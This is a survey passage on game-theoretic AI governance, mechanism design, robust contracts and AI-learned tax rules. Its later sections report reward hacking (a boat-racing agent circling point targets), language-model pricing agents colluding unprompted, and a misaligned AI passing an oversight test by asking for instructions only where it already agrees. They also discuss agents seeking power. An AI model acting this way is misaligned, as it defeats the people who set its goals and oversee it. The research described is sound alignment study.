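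The other remedy is to publish the regulators' records so that users can refuse to trust a system whose regulator has a bad reputation. A lenient regulator then loses the funding that comes with adoption. In the model, universal trust, compliance and enforcement can last if this funding exceeds the cost of enforcing, and if the penalty exceeds the cost of complying. But under the same rules, if few users trust AI to begin with, adoption brings in too little money to pay for enforcement, so regulators don't enforce and developers have no reason to comply.

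These results assume many self-interested regulators that copy whichever of them does best. Alalawi and colleagues had in mind cases such as governments delegating enforcement to private audit firms. The assumption fits less well for a single public agency with a legal duty to enforce.

The model also treats trust as a single decision to adopt. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it as checking less often in a relationship that lasts many rounds. Some users in its model always adopt without checking, some never adopt, and some check every round and leave if the system proves unsafe. Others check every round until the developer has behaved well several times in a row, then check only occasionally.

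When users check whether products are safe, a developer can profit from an unsafe product for only one round, so checking can deter unsafe products even when the official penalty is small. But once all developers are safe, users who never check do better than those who pay to check, and users stop checking. Unsafe products then become profitable again if the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.

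Bashir and colleagues find that the populations end up in one of three states: unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems that many people use, and safe systems that many people use. The safe state requires that penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and that checking is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. On this model, a government that wants safe AI should raise fines and also fund tools that make checking easier.

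### Language models as players

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play Alalawi and colleagues' game. Three agents, all running on either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played the user, the developer and the regulator. The prompt described the roles and payoffs, and the agents could not communicate. The researchers varied the cost of enforcement, the reward for catching violators and the harm from unsafe AI. In some games, the user's trust depended on the regulator's reputation. Each game lasted one round or ten.

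The researchers' main conclusion is that language-model players are more "pessimistic" than the theory's agents, meaning less trusting and more likely to defect. The detailed results vary with the model and the version of the game.

| | Trust does not depend on reputation | Trust depends on reputation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one round | Users mostly refuse, regulators often enforce, developers vary | Mostly trust, compliance and enforcement |
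| Mistral Large, one round | Trust, compliance and enforcement when enforcement is expensive | No trust, no compliance, no enforcement |

When trust did not depend on reputation, the theory usually predicted that users would trust while developers and regulators both defected. GPT-4o's users were less trusting than predicted, and its regulators were more diligent. When trust depended on reputation and enforcement was cheap, GPT-4o cooperated, as the theory predicted, but Mistral Large did the opposite.

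Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o cooperated at first but became less cooperative, while the users' trust stayed low. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell at first and then recovered. When the researchers gave one player a personality, such as making the user risk-averse or the regulator strict, games with either model mostly ended with no trust, compliance or enforcement. They tested personalities only in games where trust depended on reputation.

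Some of the distrust cannot have been strategic. In half the games, an unsafe system still gave the user a fifth of the full benefit of 4. When trust did not depend on reputation, trusting therefore earned at least 0.8 whatever the others did, and refusing earned nothing. Users played by GPT-4o still mostly refused when enforcement was expensive. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models' choices were influenced by both the payoffs and the attitudes to AI and its regulators in their training text. The researchers also compare choosing a language model to choosing a different population for a human experiment, which would make their two models from 2024 a small sample.

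The way language models play these games will matter more if companies and agencies use them to make real decisions. United Nations University's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* argues that AI agents, unlike people, work without pause and test every incentive in a system. In an inspection game, such an agent might learn an inspector's habits faster than a human compliance officer would.

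*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme on populations that contain both people and AI. It cites experiments in which a few simple programs changed how groups of people behaved. Bots that acted partly at random improved coordination in human networks, and players who always cooperated sustained cooperation among more selfish people. Most models treat artificial agents as independent, but thousands of real agents may belong to one company and act together. The law also changes while people and machines adapt to it. Han and colleagues want researchers to fit evolutionary models to experimental and field data, and to study how companies, users and regulators together shape investment in safety and the concentration of power.

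### An economy with politics inside it

The games so far start with a regulator already in place. In *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents* (Richards, Cowser and colleagues, 2026), institutions have power only if people pay for them. In the economic game, 20 members of society receive tokens each round, which they can keep, give to others or use to steal. Gifts increase the recipient's wealth, and a rich player's tokens have more effect than a poor one's. Institutions are additional players that collect fees, punish theft and hand tokens back. In the political game, each member chooses which institution to pay, if any.

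The researchers used an algorithm with 100 settings that together approximate how people play the economic game. They decided against language models because those models are weak at numerical reasoning.

They first imposed a government on a society about as unequal as Britain, with a Gini index of 0.59 (0 means equal wealth and 1 means one person owns everything). A government designed to balance wealth and equality reduced the index to about 0.20 after 30 rounds and made total wealth 38 per cent higher than without a government. As many as 14 of the 20 members could expect to be better off. The six richest, who started with over 76 per cent of the wealth, were worse off.

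The researchers then let members choose between an institution with similar redistributive policies and one that returned tokens in proportion to the fees paid. The redistributive institution attracted 39 per cent of members, including 70 per cent of the poorest group, while the proportional one attracted 35 per cent. But the proportional institution held 13.9 per cent of society's wealth, compared with 3.8 per cent for the redistributive one, because richer members supported it. Inequality rose slightly, to 0.64, though it reached 0.72 without institutions. A policy that would benefit most people can therefore fail in this society if political power follows wealth. The simulation shows the consequences of that link but is not evidence that it holds in a real country, because the model assumes it by making fees an institution's main source of strength.

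In another version of the simulation, one of the two institutions attacked anyone who had not joined it, and 87 per cent of members joined. Their joining is not evidence that they approved of the institution, because staying outside was dangerous. The institution failed to grow when a rival was already powerful enough to protect its own members. Richards and colleagues do not claim to have proved anything about real societies, because very different models can produce the same output. They use disagreements between the simulation and existing theories to find assumptions worth changing in either.

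### From directions to magnitudes

Small games are most useful for finding the direction of an effect and the conditions it depends on. In the inspection game, the violation rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the value of a catch. With a cost of 1 and a value of 4, the rate is 25 per cent, but this figure is only an illustration because nobody has measured what a catch is worth to a real regulator. If the value is 2, half of companies violate, and if it is 10, a tenth do. In all three cases, cheaper inspections lead to fewer violations.

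Even the direction of a predicted effect can change with the conditions, as it does for fines when a statute fixes the inspection rate. Officials can often check such conditions without measuring payoffs, such as whether the law sets a minimum number of inspections, whether a regulator's income depends on the industry it oversees, and whether the public can see its enforcement record. They can also look for side effects a game predicts. After raising a fine, for example, a government should count inspections as well as convictions.

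Measuring the payoffs would be harder. Fines and inspection budgets are often public, and companies can estimate what compliance costs them, but a regulator's reputation has no price. A researcher could choose the value the regulator places on catching a violation so that the model reproduces the observed violation rate, then test whether the model also predicts another result, such as how far violations fall when a new tool makes inspections cheaper.

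## Designing rules for people who act in their own interest

Mechanism design starts with a desired outcome and works backwards to rules that would produce it, whereas the games in the previous section were used to predict behaviour from given rules. The main difficulty is that people know things the planner doesn't, such as how much a permit is worth to them, and may gain by misreporting this information.

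### Three bids for one permit

Suppose a city has one permit for a coffee stall outside a station and wants it to go to the trader who values it most. The permit is worth $100 a day to Ana, $70 to Ben and $40 to Cleo, but each trader knows only their own figure. The city asks for sealed bids and gives the permit to the highest bidder, who pays their own bid in a first-price auction or the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. The table shows what Ana gains if Ben and Cleo each bid what the permit is worth to them.

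| Ana's bid | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | −$20 | $30 |
| $100 (honest) | $0 | $30 |
| $71 | $29 | $30 |
| $60 (loses) | $0 | $0 |

In the first-price auction, Ana gains nothing by bidding her true value of $100, because she would pay all of it if she won. She would like to bid just above Ben, but she has to guess his bid, and if she guesses too low, the permit goes to him even though it is worth less to him. In the second-price auction, her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. She wants to win whenever the price is below $100, and bidding $100 ensures that, whatever the others do. Ben can't gain by lying either, because to win he would have to bid more than $100, and he would then pay $100 for a permit worth $70 to him.

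A mechanism is truthful if reporting one's real preferences is always a best choice, so the second-price auction is truthful and the first-price auction isn't. Tacchetti and colleagues mention a third rule, under which the highest bidder pays a price fixed in advance, which encourages people to exaggerate how much they value the item.

The second-price auction gives the permit to the trader who values it most, but it doesn't raise the most money. *Optimal Auctions Through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A second-price auction raises 1/3 on average. If the seller also refuses any bid below 1/2, the average rises to 5/12, and bidding honestly is still each bidder's best strategy. But a quarter of the time both bidders' values are below 1/2, and nobody gets the item. A minimum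 bid therefore suits a city that wants revenue, but not one that wants the permit used.

### The revelation principle

According to the revelation principle, if a mechanism produces a result in equilibrium, another mechanism can produce the same result with everyone reporting honestly. A designer therefore can't achieve more with a mechanism under which people lie.

*Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) sketches the proof by adding an "interface layer" between the people and the original mechanism. For example, in a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, each bidder's equilibrium bid is half of what the item is worth to them. With the interface added, each bidder reports a value, and the interface bids half of it for them. Lying to the interface has the same effect as placing a different bid in the original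 auction. Half their true value was already their best bid, so neither bidder gains by lying, and the winner and price are the same as before.

Being honest with the interface is only as safe as playing the strategy that the interface replaces. In this example, honesty is a bidder's best choice if the other bidder is honest too, whereas in a second-price auction it is best even if the others lie or make mistakes. The principle lets designers restrict their search to honest mechanisms without missing anything better, but it doesn't guarantee that a good mechanism exists.

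### Charging people for their effect on others

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends the second-price auction to other collective decisions. The planner asks everyone what each outcome is worth to them and chooses the outcome with the highest total. Each person then pays for the loss that their participation causes everyone else:

payment = (best total the others could have had without this person) − (total the others get from the chosen outcome)

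Suppose three households are deciding whether to build a footbridge that costs $90, which they would split equally.

| Household | Value of bridge | Share of cost | Net benefit | VCG payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $80 | $30 | $50 | $25 |
| B | $25 | $30 | −$5 | $0 |
| C | $10 | $30 | −$20 | $0 |

The net benefits add up to $25, so the households build the bridge. Without A, the total would have been −$25 and there would have been no bridge. A's participation therefore costs the other two $25, and A pays that on top of its share. B and C don't change the decision, so they pay nothing extra.

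A household's final gain equals its own net benefit plus everyone else's, minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. Each household therefore does best when the decision maximises the true total, which an honest report helps to achieve. To block the bridge, C would have to claim a loss of more than $45, and it would then pay $45 to avoid a loss of $20. The second-price auction follows the same formula. Ana pays $70 because her participation deprives Ben of a permit worth $70 to him.

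The mechanism leaves $25 that isn't needed for the bridge, and this money has to leave the group to keep everyone honest. If the households split it equally, B could claim a loss of $25 instead of $5. The bridge would still go ahead, but A's payment would rise to $45 and B's share of the refund would rise from $8.33 to $15.

The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the late 1970s that this problem is general. No mechanism can always choose the efficient outcome, make honesty best whatever the others do, and also balance its budget. Tacchetti and colleagues attribute this result to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem doesn't involve budgets. As Conitzer and Sandholm state it, if there are at least three possible outcomes, any way of combining preferences that isn't a dictatorship will sometimes give somebody a reason to lie.

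A designer can reduce the surplus, though, by giving each household a refund that depends only on what the other households report, so no household can increase its own refund by changing its report. Tacchetti and colleagues describe neural networks that learn such refund formulas and return as much money as possible while keeping the mechanism truthful and efficient.

VCG also assumes that everyone is neutral about risk, doesn't care what happens to friends or enemies, and values money independently of everything else. Conitzer and Sandholm call this standard assumption "quite unrealistic". The formula counts a dollar equally no matter who offers it, so a rich household's convenience can outweigh a poor household's need. This equal weighting is a value judgment, and proving that people do best by being honest doesn't justify it.

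The proof also assumes that people act alone. If B and C both claim a loss of $100, there is no bridge, and neither of them pays anything, because each could have dropped out without changing the decision. Software may also collude. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes language models that set companies' prices above competitive levels, although nobody had told them to collude. Tacchetti and colleagues found in an experiment that bidding programs that learned by trial and error colluded more often in repeated first-price auctions than in second-price ones. Announcing the lowest bid that would have won made the first-price auctions more competitive.

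### Letting a computer search for the rules

VCG is a general-purpose mechanism, but it requires payments that may be politically impossible, as they are in most votes. Conitzer and Sandholm proposed having a computer design a new mechanism for each situation instead. The designer supplies the possible outcomes, the preferences each person might have, how likely those preferences are, and a formula for scoring outcomes. The computer then looks for the truthful mechanism with the highest expected score. That mechanism only has to work for the preferences the designer supplied, so it may exist even where impossibility results rule out a mechanism that works for all preferences.

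The difficulty of the search depends on whether the mechanism may use chance. If it may, the computer chooses the probability of each outcome for every combination of reports. For every true preference and every possible lie, the expected benefit of telling the truth must be at least as great as that of lying. These conditions and the score involve only sums of the unknown probabilities multiplied by known numbers, so the computer can use linear programming, a standard and fairly fast method. If the mechanism must choose an outcome with certainty, the problem is NP-complete even with two people, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Allowing chance never lowers the best score and sometimes raises it.

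Even linear programming is impractical for large auctions. With five bidders, ten items and ten possible values for each item, there are 10⁵⁰ combinations of reports, and the mechanism needs a table with an entry for each. RegretNet, which Dütting and colleagues first posted in 2017, replaces this table with two neural networks that take all the bids as input. One calculates each bidder's chance of getting each item, and the other calculates the payments. The payment network can charge a bidder at most what she says her expected allocation is worth, so an honest bidder doesn't expect to lose by taking part.

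Nothing in this design makes honesty best, so the researchers measure how far it falls short. A bidder's regret is the most she could gain by lying while the other bids stay the same:

regret = max over *r* of *u*(*r*) − *u*(*v*)

Here *v* stands for her true values, *r* is any report she could make, and *u* is her gain from a report, measured by her true values. In the first-price auction above, Ana's regret was about $30, because she would gain nothing by bidding honestly and almost $30 by bidding just over $70. Her regret in the second-price auction was zero.

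During training, the program repeatedly draws bidders' values from a known distribution, searches for each bidder's most profitable lie, and then adjusts both networks to reduce a loss. For a single bidder with regret *R*, the loss is

−revenue + *λR* + (*ρ*/2)*R*²

The program raises *λ* as long as regret remains and raises *ρ* on a fixed schedule, so the penalty on auctions that reward lying keeps growing. An auction that collects a lot of money only because it assumes honest bids will eventually score worse than one that gives bidders less reason to lie.

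With three bidders and ten items, RegretNet raised 5.541 on average, compared with 5.310 from selling each item in its own best auction and 5.009 from selling all ten as a bundle. Its measured regret was below 0.002. With five bidders, its advantage over separate auctions shrank to about 1 per cent. Nobody knows the best auction for either case, but theorists do know it for a simpler case with one buyer and two items. There, RegretNet raised 0.554, slightly above the maximum of 0.550 for a truthful auction. The excess must come from the remaining regret or from chance in the test sample.

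### Why low measured regret is not a proof

A proof covering every possible bid shows that no one can gain by lying in a second-price auction. RegretNet's regret figure is an average over sampled bidders, so a few of them could still gain a lot by lying. The figure also depends on a search for profitable lies, and it will be too low if the search misses them.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They first looked for the best lie about each item separately, then used those lies as starting points for a search over all the items at once. The table shows their results for three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder.

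| Auction network | Regret under its own test | Regret under the new test | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretNet's reported regret held up, probably because its original test had started from 1,000 random lies for each bidder. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) introduced RegretFormer, whose test had started from only one. RegretFormer's true regret was at least 70 times the reported figure, and You and colleagues conclude that its high revenue probably depends on bidders not exploiting this. For ALGnet, the reported regret was lower than what a bidder could gain by lying about a single item, so the original test had missed even simple lies. The new test is much faster than an equally thorough random search, taking about 1 hour instead of 217 in the largest case.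 But it is still a search, so it can only put a lower bound on regret.

Some designs guarantee that honesty is the best strategy. For a single buyer, Dütting and colleagues built a second network, RochetNet, which learns a menu of allocations and prices. The buyer receives whichever option is best according to his report. Since his report can't change the menu, lying can't get him a better option. The researchers also used RochetNet's menus to guess the best auction for a case nobody had solved, then proved the guess correct.

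*GemNet* (2024) extends menus to several bidders. Two bidders may choose the same item, so the program adjusts prices after training until that can't happen. The resulting auction is exactly truthful for bidders who want one item or value each item independently of the rest.

In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) use formal verification instead. They consider the sale of one item to bidders whose values are related, as when several companies bid for the same oil field. Such an auction is truthful if a winner would still win after raising her bid, and if she pays the lowest bid that would have won. The allocation rule that would raise the most money often breaks the first condition, because when values are related, a higher bid from one person also changes what the seller can expect from the others.

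The researchers train a very small network to imitate that rule. The network is too small to copy the fine detail, where most of the violations are. An exact mathematical method then checks every possible combination of bids. If it finds a violation, the researchers either retrain the network with that case as a counterexample or raise the winner's price until the violation disappears. They tested 65 distributions of bidders' values, some based on real data. In their main comparison, revenue averaged 0.26 per cent below an upper limit that no truthful auction can reach, compared with 2.7 per cent for a version of RegretNet that they had made exactly truthful. The network must stay tiny to provide this certainty, and the method so far covers only sales of a single item, or of identical items when each bidder wants one.

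Researchers are also applying this search beyond auctions. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an AI coding agent repeatedly redesigned the set-up in which language models write strategies for social dilemmas, and its versions led to better results than human-designed ones. Other researchers use similar methods to learn tax schedules.

These auction experiments used simulated bidders, each a set of numbers drawn from a distribution that the designer knew. In an exactly truthful auction, honesty is a bidder's best choice, but people may not recognise this. Ana can follow the argument for bidding honestly in a second-price auction in a minute, but a bidder in a neural-network auction has to trust somebody else's proof.

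### Contracts for agents with unknown options

The designer of an auction knows that bidders can only submit bids, but an employer usually can't list everything a worker might do. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) judges each contract by its worst possible result, and on that basis argues for paying the worker a fixed share of the output.

Suppose the employer knows of one action the agent can take, which produces 100 on average and costs him 25 in effort. She sees the output but not the action. Neither output nor the agent's pay can fall below zero. She offers him a share *α* of the output.

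1. The known action would give the agent 100*α* − 25 after his costs.
2. If he does something else, it must be at least as good for him. Since effort never costs less than nothing, his average pay is therefore at least 100*α* − 25.
3. For every unit the agent receives, the employer keeps (1 − *α*)/*α*.
4. The employer is therefore sure to get, on average, at least (1 − *α*)/*α* × (100*α* − 25), which equals 125 − 100*α* − 25/*α*.

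This guarantee is largest, at 25, when *α* is one half. In general, if the known action produces *y* at cost *c*, the best share is √(*c*/*y*) and the guarantee is (√*y* − √*c*)². With a share of 0.3, the guarantee would be only about 12, because the agent would have little reason to choose the known action. With a share of 0.8, it would be about 14, because he would keep most of the output. If he takes the known action with a share of one half, the employer gets 50. In the worst case, he discovers an effortless action that produces only 50, which would leave him just as well off but give her 25.

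Carroll proves that no single contract, however complicated, guarantees the employer more than one that pays the agent a fixed share. The employer knows for certain only the least the agent will accept, and a fixed share turns that into a minimum for the employer. Kambhampati (2022) later showed, in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, that she can do better by choosing at random among several fixed shares, if she regards the randomness as protection against the worst case.

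The guarantee depends on output never falling below zero. Suppose the agent can take a gamble that requires no effort and has a 60 per cent chance of producing 100 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 1,000. With a half share of the output, he expects 30 from the gamble and 25 from the known action, so he gambles, and the employer expects to lose 370.

If she knows that the loss can't exceed some amount *D*, she can adapt the contract. Carroll notes that the best one then pays a share of output measured from the worst possible result rather than from zero. In this example, the guarantee becomes

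125 − 10√(100 + *D*)

This is 25 when *D* is zero, and it falls to zero when *D* is 56.25. If the agent could do more damage than that, no single contract guarantees that the employer will gain by hiring him. With *D* at 1,000, even the best contract guarantees only that her average loss won't exceed about 207, so an employer who judges by the worst case shouldn't hire him.

A second problem is that the agent may benefit privately from a harmful action. Carroll writes that his model doesn't suit cases where such benefits could be very large, as when an agent can steal all the output. In the example, the guarantee disappears once an unknown action might be worth 75 to the agent, the entire surplus from the known action.

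AISI asks how to balance reducing the probability that an AI agent does severe harm against keeping it useful. Suppose the employer could make harm impossible by restricting the agent's access, but this would cut the output of the known action from 100 to 64. Her guarantee would then be (8 − 5)², or 9. That is worse than the 25 she could have from a harmless agent with full access, but much better than a possible loss of 207. In practice, nobody can say exactly how much damage an AI agent could do or how much a restriction would reduce its usefulness. AISI also asks whether training a system to pursue only near-term goals would make it less likely to seek power, and how much less useful it would be.

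### Rewards as incomplete contracts

For an AI system, the nearest equivalent of pay is the reward it receives in training. Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give similar reasons for gaps in reward formulas. In one boat-racing game, a system that OpenAI rewarded for points learned to circle around the targets that earned them and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such mistakes are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for an imperfect reward.

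Economists have studied how to design rules for people who act in their own interest. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, the teachers may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The school can do better by paying a fixed salary and accepting a weaker incentive to raise scores. By the same reasoning, the designer of a self-driving car might weaken the reward for speed, because a strong one would overwhelm the less reliable reward for being considerate to other drivers. This argument also applies to regulators who set numerical targets.

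Another idea comes from the economics of job applications, where a qualification can reveal ability if able people find it easier to obtain. An AI system loses more of its own reward by letting a human overrule its decisions if its aims differ from the human's. Its willingness to ask for instructions might therefore reveal how well their aims match. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system with different aims could still pass this test by asking often, but only about decisions on which it already agrees with people.

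Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main argument concerns what people do when a contract doesn't cover a situation. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A human worker with the same contract will walk around the vase because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. In effect, her contract contains a term that nobody wrote down. Courts and social norms supply such terms, and the two researchers believe that AI systems will need a way to consult them too.

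Language models have made part of this easier since 2018. They can weigh a rule's purpose against its wording much as people do, at least in short stories, and would presumably recognise that a mover shouldn't break a vase. But the human worker also has something to lose if she ignores the unwritten term. A system that can state the norm still needs a reason to follow it when its reward favours breaking it.

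Adding a rule against breaking things would not solve the problem either, because the right action depends on what the people affected believe and value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine two cases with the same robot, boxes and vase. In the first, the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, so nobody cares about the vase. In the second, the vase is sacred, and the patients themselves believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make them less likely to recover.

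## Tax and redistribution rules learned by AI

Unlike bidders in an auction, who only decide what to report, taxpayers also decide how much to work, and that decision depends on the tax. A tax designer must therefore predict how people will respond to a rule while searching for a good one. Several research groups have built programs that learn the rule and the response together in a simulated economy, and some have then tested the learned rules on people.

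### Learning at two speeds

Suppose a worker earns 100 coins a year and pays 20 per cent tax. A planner that cares only about revenue raises the rate to 60 per cent. In the first year the worker carries on as before, and revenue rises from 20 coins to 60. Then she decides the extra effort isn't worth it and cuts her earnings to 30, so revenue settles at 18. A planner that judged the new rate after one year would count it a success, even though it ends up lowering revenue. It could also misjudge a tax cut. If the rate returns to 20 per cent but the worker goes on earning 30 for a while, revenue drops to 6, and the cut looks like a failure.

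The agents' inner loop therefore has to run faster than the planner's outer loop. *LLM Economist*, a simulation in which language models play both the workers and the planner, measured how much this matters by varying how many steps the workers got to adapt before the planner could change the tax again.

| Steps in a tax year | Welfare reached (% of estimated optimum) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3 |
| 16 | 64.9 |
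| 64 | 84.9 |
| 128 | 90.0 |
| 256 | 90.0 |

The runs with short tax years were shorter overall, but each still contained more than 30 tax years, compared with 23 in the run with the longest years. The planners in the short-year runs had plenty of chances to change the tax, but they learned from misleading results. Workers needed about 120 steps to settle after a change, which explains why years longer than 128 steps brought no further gain.

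In *The AI Economist*, the workers and the planner learn together, but the workers start first. They spend 50 million steps in an economy without taxes. The researchers then introduce taxes under a cap that rises gradually, and at first they make the planner choose rates almost at random so that workers experience many different tax schedules. The planner begins to improve its rates only after roughly 30 million steps of near-random taxes. When it started earlier, it failed to find better rates, partly because the workers' clumsy behaviour distorted its score. High taxes early in training can also teach workers that doing nothing is best, and they then stop learning.

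A planner may also need to change its method as the agents change. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a planner that could pay or fine two players in a repeated game where each had an incentive to exploit the other. It first learned to reward cooperation. As cooperation became more common, the rewards became expensive, and the planner switched to punishing players who didn't cooperate.

### A small economy of builders and gatherers

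Researchers at Salesforce and Harvard University released *The AI Economist* in 2020 and published a revised version in 2022. Its simulated economy is a grid where four or ten workers collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Workers differ in skill. In the four-worker economy of the 2020 version, a house earned the least skilled worker 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. Each worker learns to maximise a utility that rises with coins, though less with each additional coin, and falls with effort. Without assigned jobs, the less skilled workers learn to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled learn to buy them and build.

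One run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner, a neural network, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. Its inputs include incomes and trades but not the workers' skills. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and shares it equally among all the workers.

The planner's main objective is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the workers' total income. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same number of coins and 0 when one worker has them all. Suppose three workers earn 20 coins each, a fourth earns 200, and the planner takes 80 per cent of each worker's first 40 coins and 50 per cent of the rest.

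| | Earnings | Tax | Equal share of revenue | Final coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three workers | 20 | 16 | 40 | 44 |
| Fourth worker | 200 | 112 | 40 | 128 |

Without the tax, equality is about 0.31 and the score is 0.31 × 260, or about 80. With the tax, equality rises to about 0.68, and the score rises to 176 if everyone works as hard as before. If total income fell from 260 to 120 but the workers' final shares stayed the same, the taxed economy would still score slightly higher than the untaxed one. Someone who cared more about output would prefer the untaxed economy in that case.

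### The Saez formula

The main rival to the learned tax was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate on an additional unit of income as

*τ* = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

Here *G* is the weight the planner gives to extra income for people above that point. The elasticity, *e*, is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep rises by 1 per cent. The tail parameter, *a*, describes how incomes are distributed at the top. It is the average income of people above a threshold divided by the difference between that average and the threshold. If the threshold is $500,000 and people above it earn $1.5 million on average, *a* is 1.5.

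If the planner gives no weight to extra income for the richest people, *G* is zero and the top rate is 1/(1 + *a* × *e*). With *a* at 1.5 and the elasticity *e* at 0.25, the rate is 73 per cent.

1. The average top earner has $1 million above the threshold, so the increase brings in $10,000 if she changes nothing.
2. She was keeping about 27 cents of each extra dollar and now keeps one cent less, a fall of 3.7 per cent.
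3. With an elasticity of 0.25, her income falls by a quarter of that percentage, or about $13,750.
4. The government loses 73 per cent of that income in tax, which is $10,000.

The gain and the loss cancel out, so a higher rate would raise no more money. If the elasticity is 0.5, people respond twice as strongly, and the best top rate drops to 57 per cent. Economists can observe the distribution of incomes, but they have to estimate the elasticity, and a modest difference in that estimate changes the best rate considerably.

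Saez's formula describes an economy in which the planner sets taxes once and each person responds independently. The researchers first tested their program in such an economy, with 100 workers who chose only how long to work. The learned rates closely matched the formula's, and welfare did not differ significantly under the two taxes. The test was important because failing it would have been a reason to distrust the program's results in economies where the best tax is unknown.

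In the building economy, workers' decisions affect one another. When the tax on the most skilled worker's higher earnings goes up, she buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the gatherers earn less even though their own tax rates have not changed. The usual method of estimating an elasticity, from incomes observed under different tax rates, gave 0.87, but the formula produced the highest welfare with an elasticity of about 3. With a tail parameter of 1.5 and no weight on extra income for the richest, the top rate would be 43 per cent at the first value and 18 per cent at the second, so an economist who relied on the usual estimate would have set too high a top rate in this economy.

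### What the planner learned

In the 2020 version of *The AI Economist*, the learned taxes scored 16 per cent higher than Saez's formula on equality times productivity. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. In the 2022 version, the advantage over the formula was 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten. The later comparison was fairer because the researchers tried many elasticities and used the best one in the formula, whereas in 2020 they had estimated the elasticity from observed incomes. When they instead trained the planner to maximise the workers' utility, with more weight on poorer workers, its advantage was 8 per cent with four workers and 2 per cent with ten.

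The researchers also compared the learned taxes with a version of the US federal income tax. The US schedule often scored higher than Saez's formula on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers, so comparing the learned taxes only with the formula can overstate their advantage over the best alternative. The learned taxes had the highest average score in all six versions of the economy, but in one of them the difference from the US schedule could have been due to chance.

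Tacchetti and colleagues object that the original study's rates exceeded 50 per cent at every income level and reached 80 per cent on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. In the 2022 version, the pattern for the main four-worker economy is less regular, with the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest in the brackets on either side. High rates on low incomes don't necessarily make the poor worse off. In the example above, the three poorer workers face the 80 per cent rate and still end up with more than twice what they earned, because everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. However, the rate gives them less incentive to earn more.

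Taxes discourage work less in a small simulation than they would in a country. When four workers share the revenue equally, each gets back a quarter of the tax they pay, so at an 80 per cent rate a worker loses only 60 of every extra 100 coins earned. With ten workers the loss is 72 coins, and in a country of millions it would be almost exactly 80. Simulated workers therefore have an incentive to keep working under high taxes that real taxpayers lack, which is a good reason not to copy the tax rates learned in simulation.

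The tax rates also depend on the map. When the researchers repeated the training in the same economy, the program found similar schedules. The schedules differed much more when they changed the barriers, the number of workers, the starting positions or the objective. In one layout, water divided the map into two halves, and only the top half had both wood and stone. The best tax on high incomes then depended on whether the most skilled workers started in the top half. The researchers take this as evidence that the method adapts well, but say they have no intuitive explanation of the schedules. Anyone who wanted to use the method for a real country would first have to know which of that country's features affect the best tax rates, as the water did in the simulation.

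The workers also learned to game the tax. Suppose a schedule takes 60 per cent of the first 100 coins in a year and 20 per cent of the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 120 in total. If she earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second, she pays only 80. High earners in the simulation learned to shift income this way under both the learned taxes and Saez's formula, which charged lower rates on some higher incomes. They didn't do it under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income and so penalise uneven earnings. The learned taxes lost more revenue as gaming increased but still collected the most overall. The gaming emerged without anyone programming it, which is a strength of the method. But the workers could only move income between years, not hide it, so the planner never had to deal with evasion.

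### The test with people

The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* also reports an experiment with US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They played five-minute games in groups of four under each of four tax systems: no tax, the US schedule, Saez's formula and a learned schedule. They received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility in the game.

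The learned tax did about as well as Saez's formula on equality multiplied by productivity, the objective the researchers had designed it for. On that measure, only its advantage over having no tax was statistically significant. It beat all three alternatives on a second measure, an average of the players' utilities that gave more weight to players with fewer coins. The researchers report each measure for a different batch of games.

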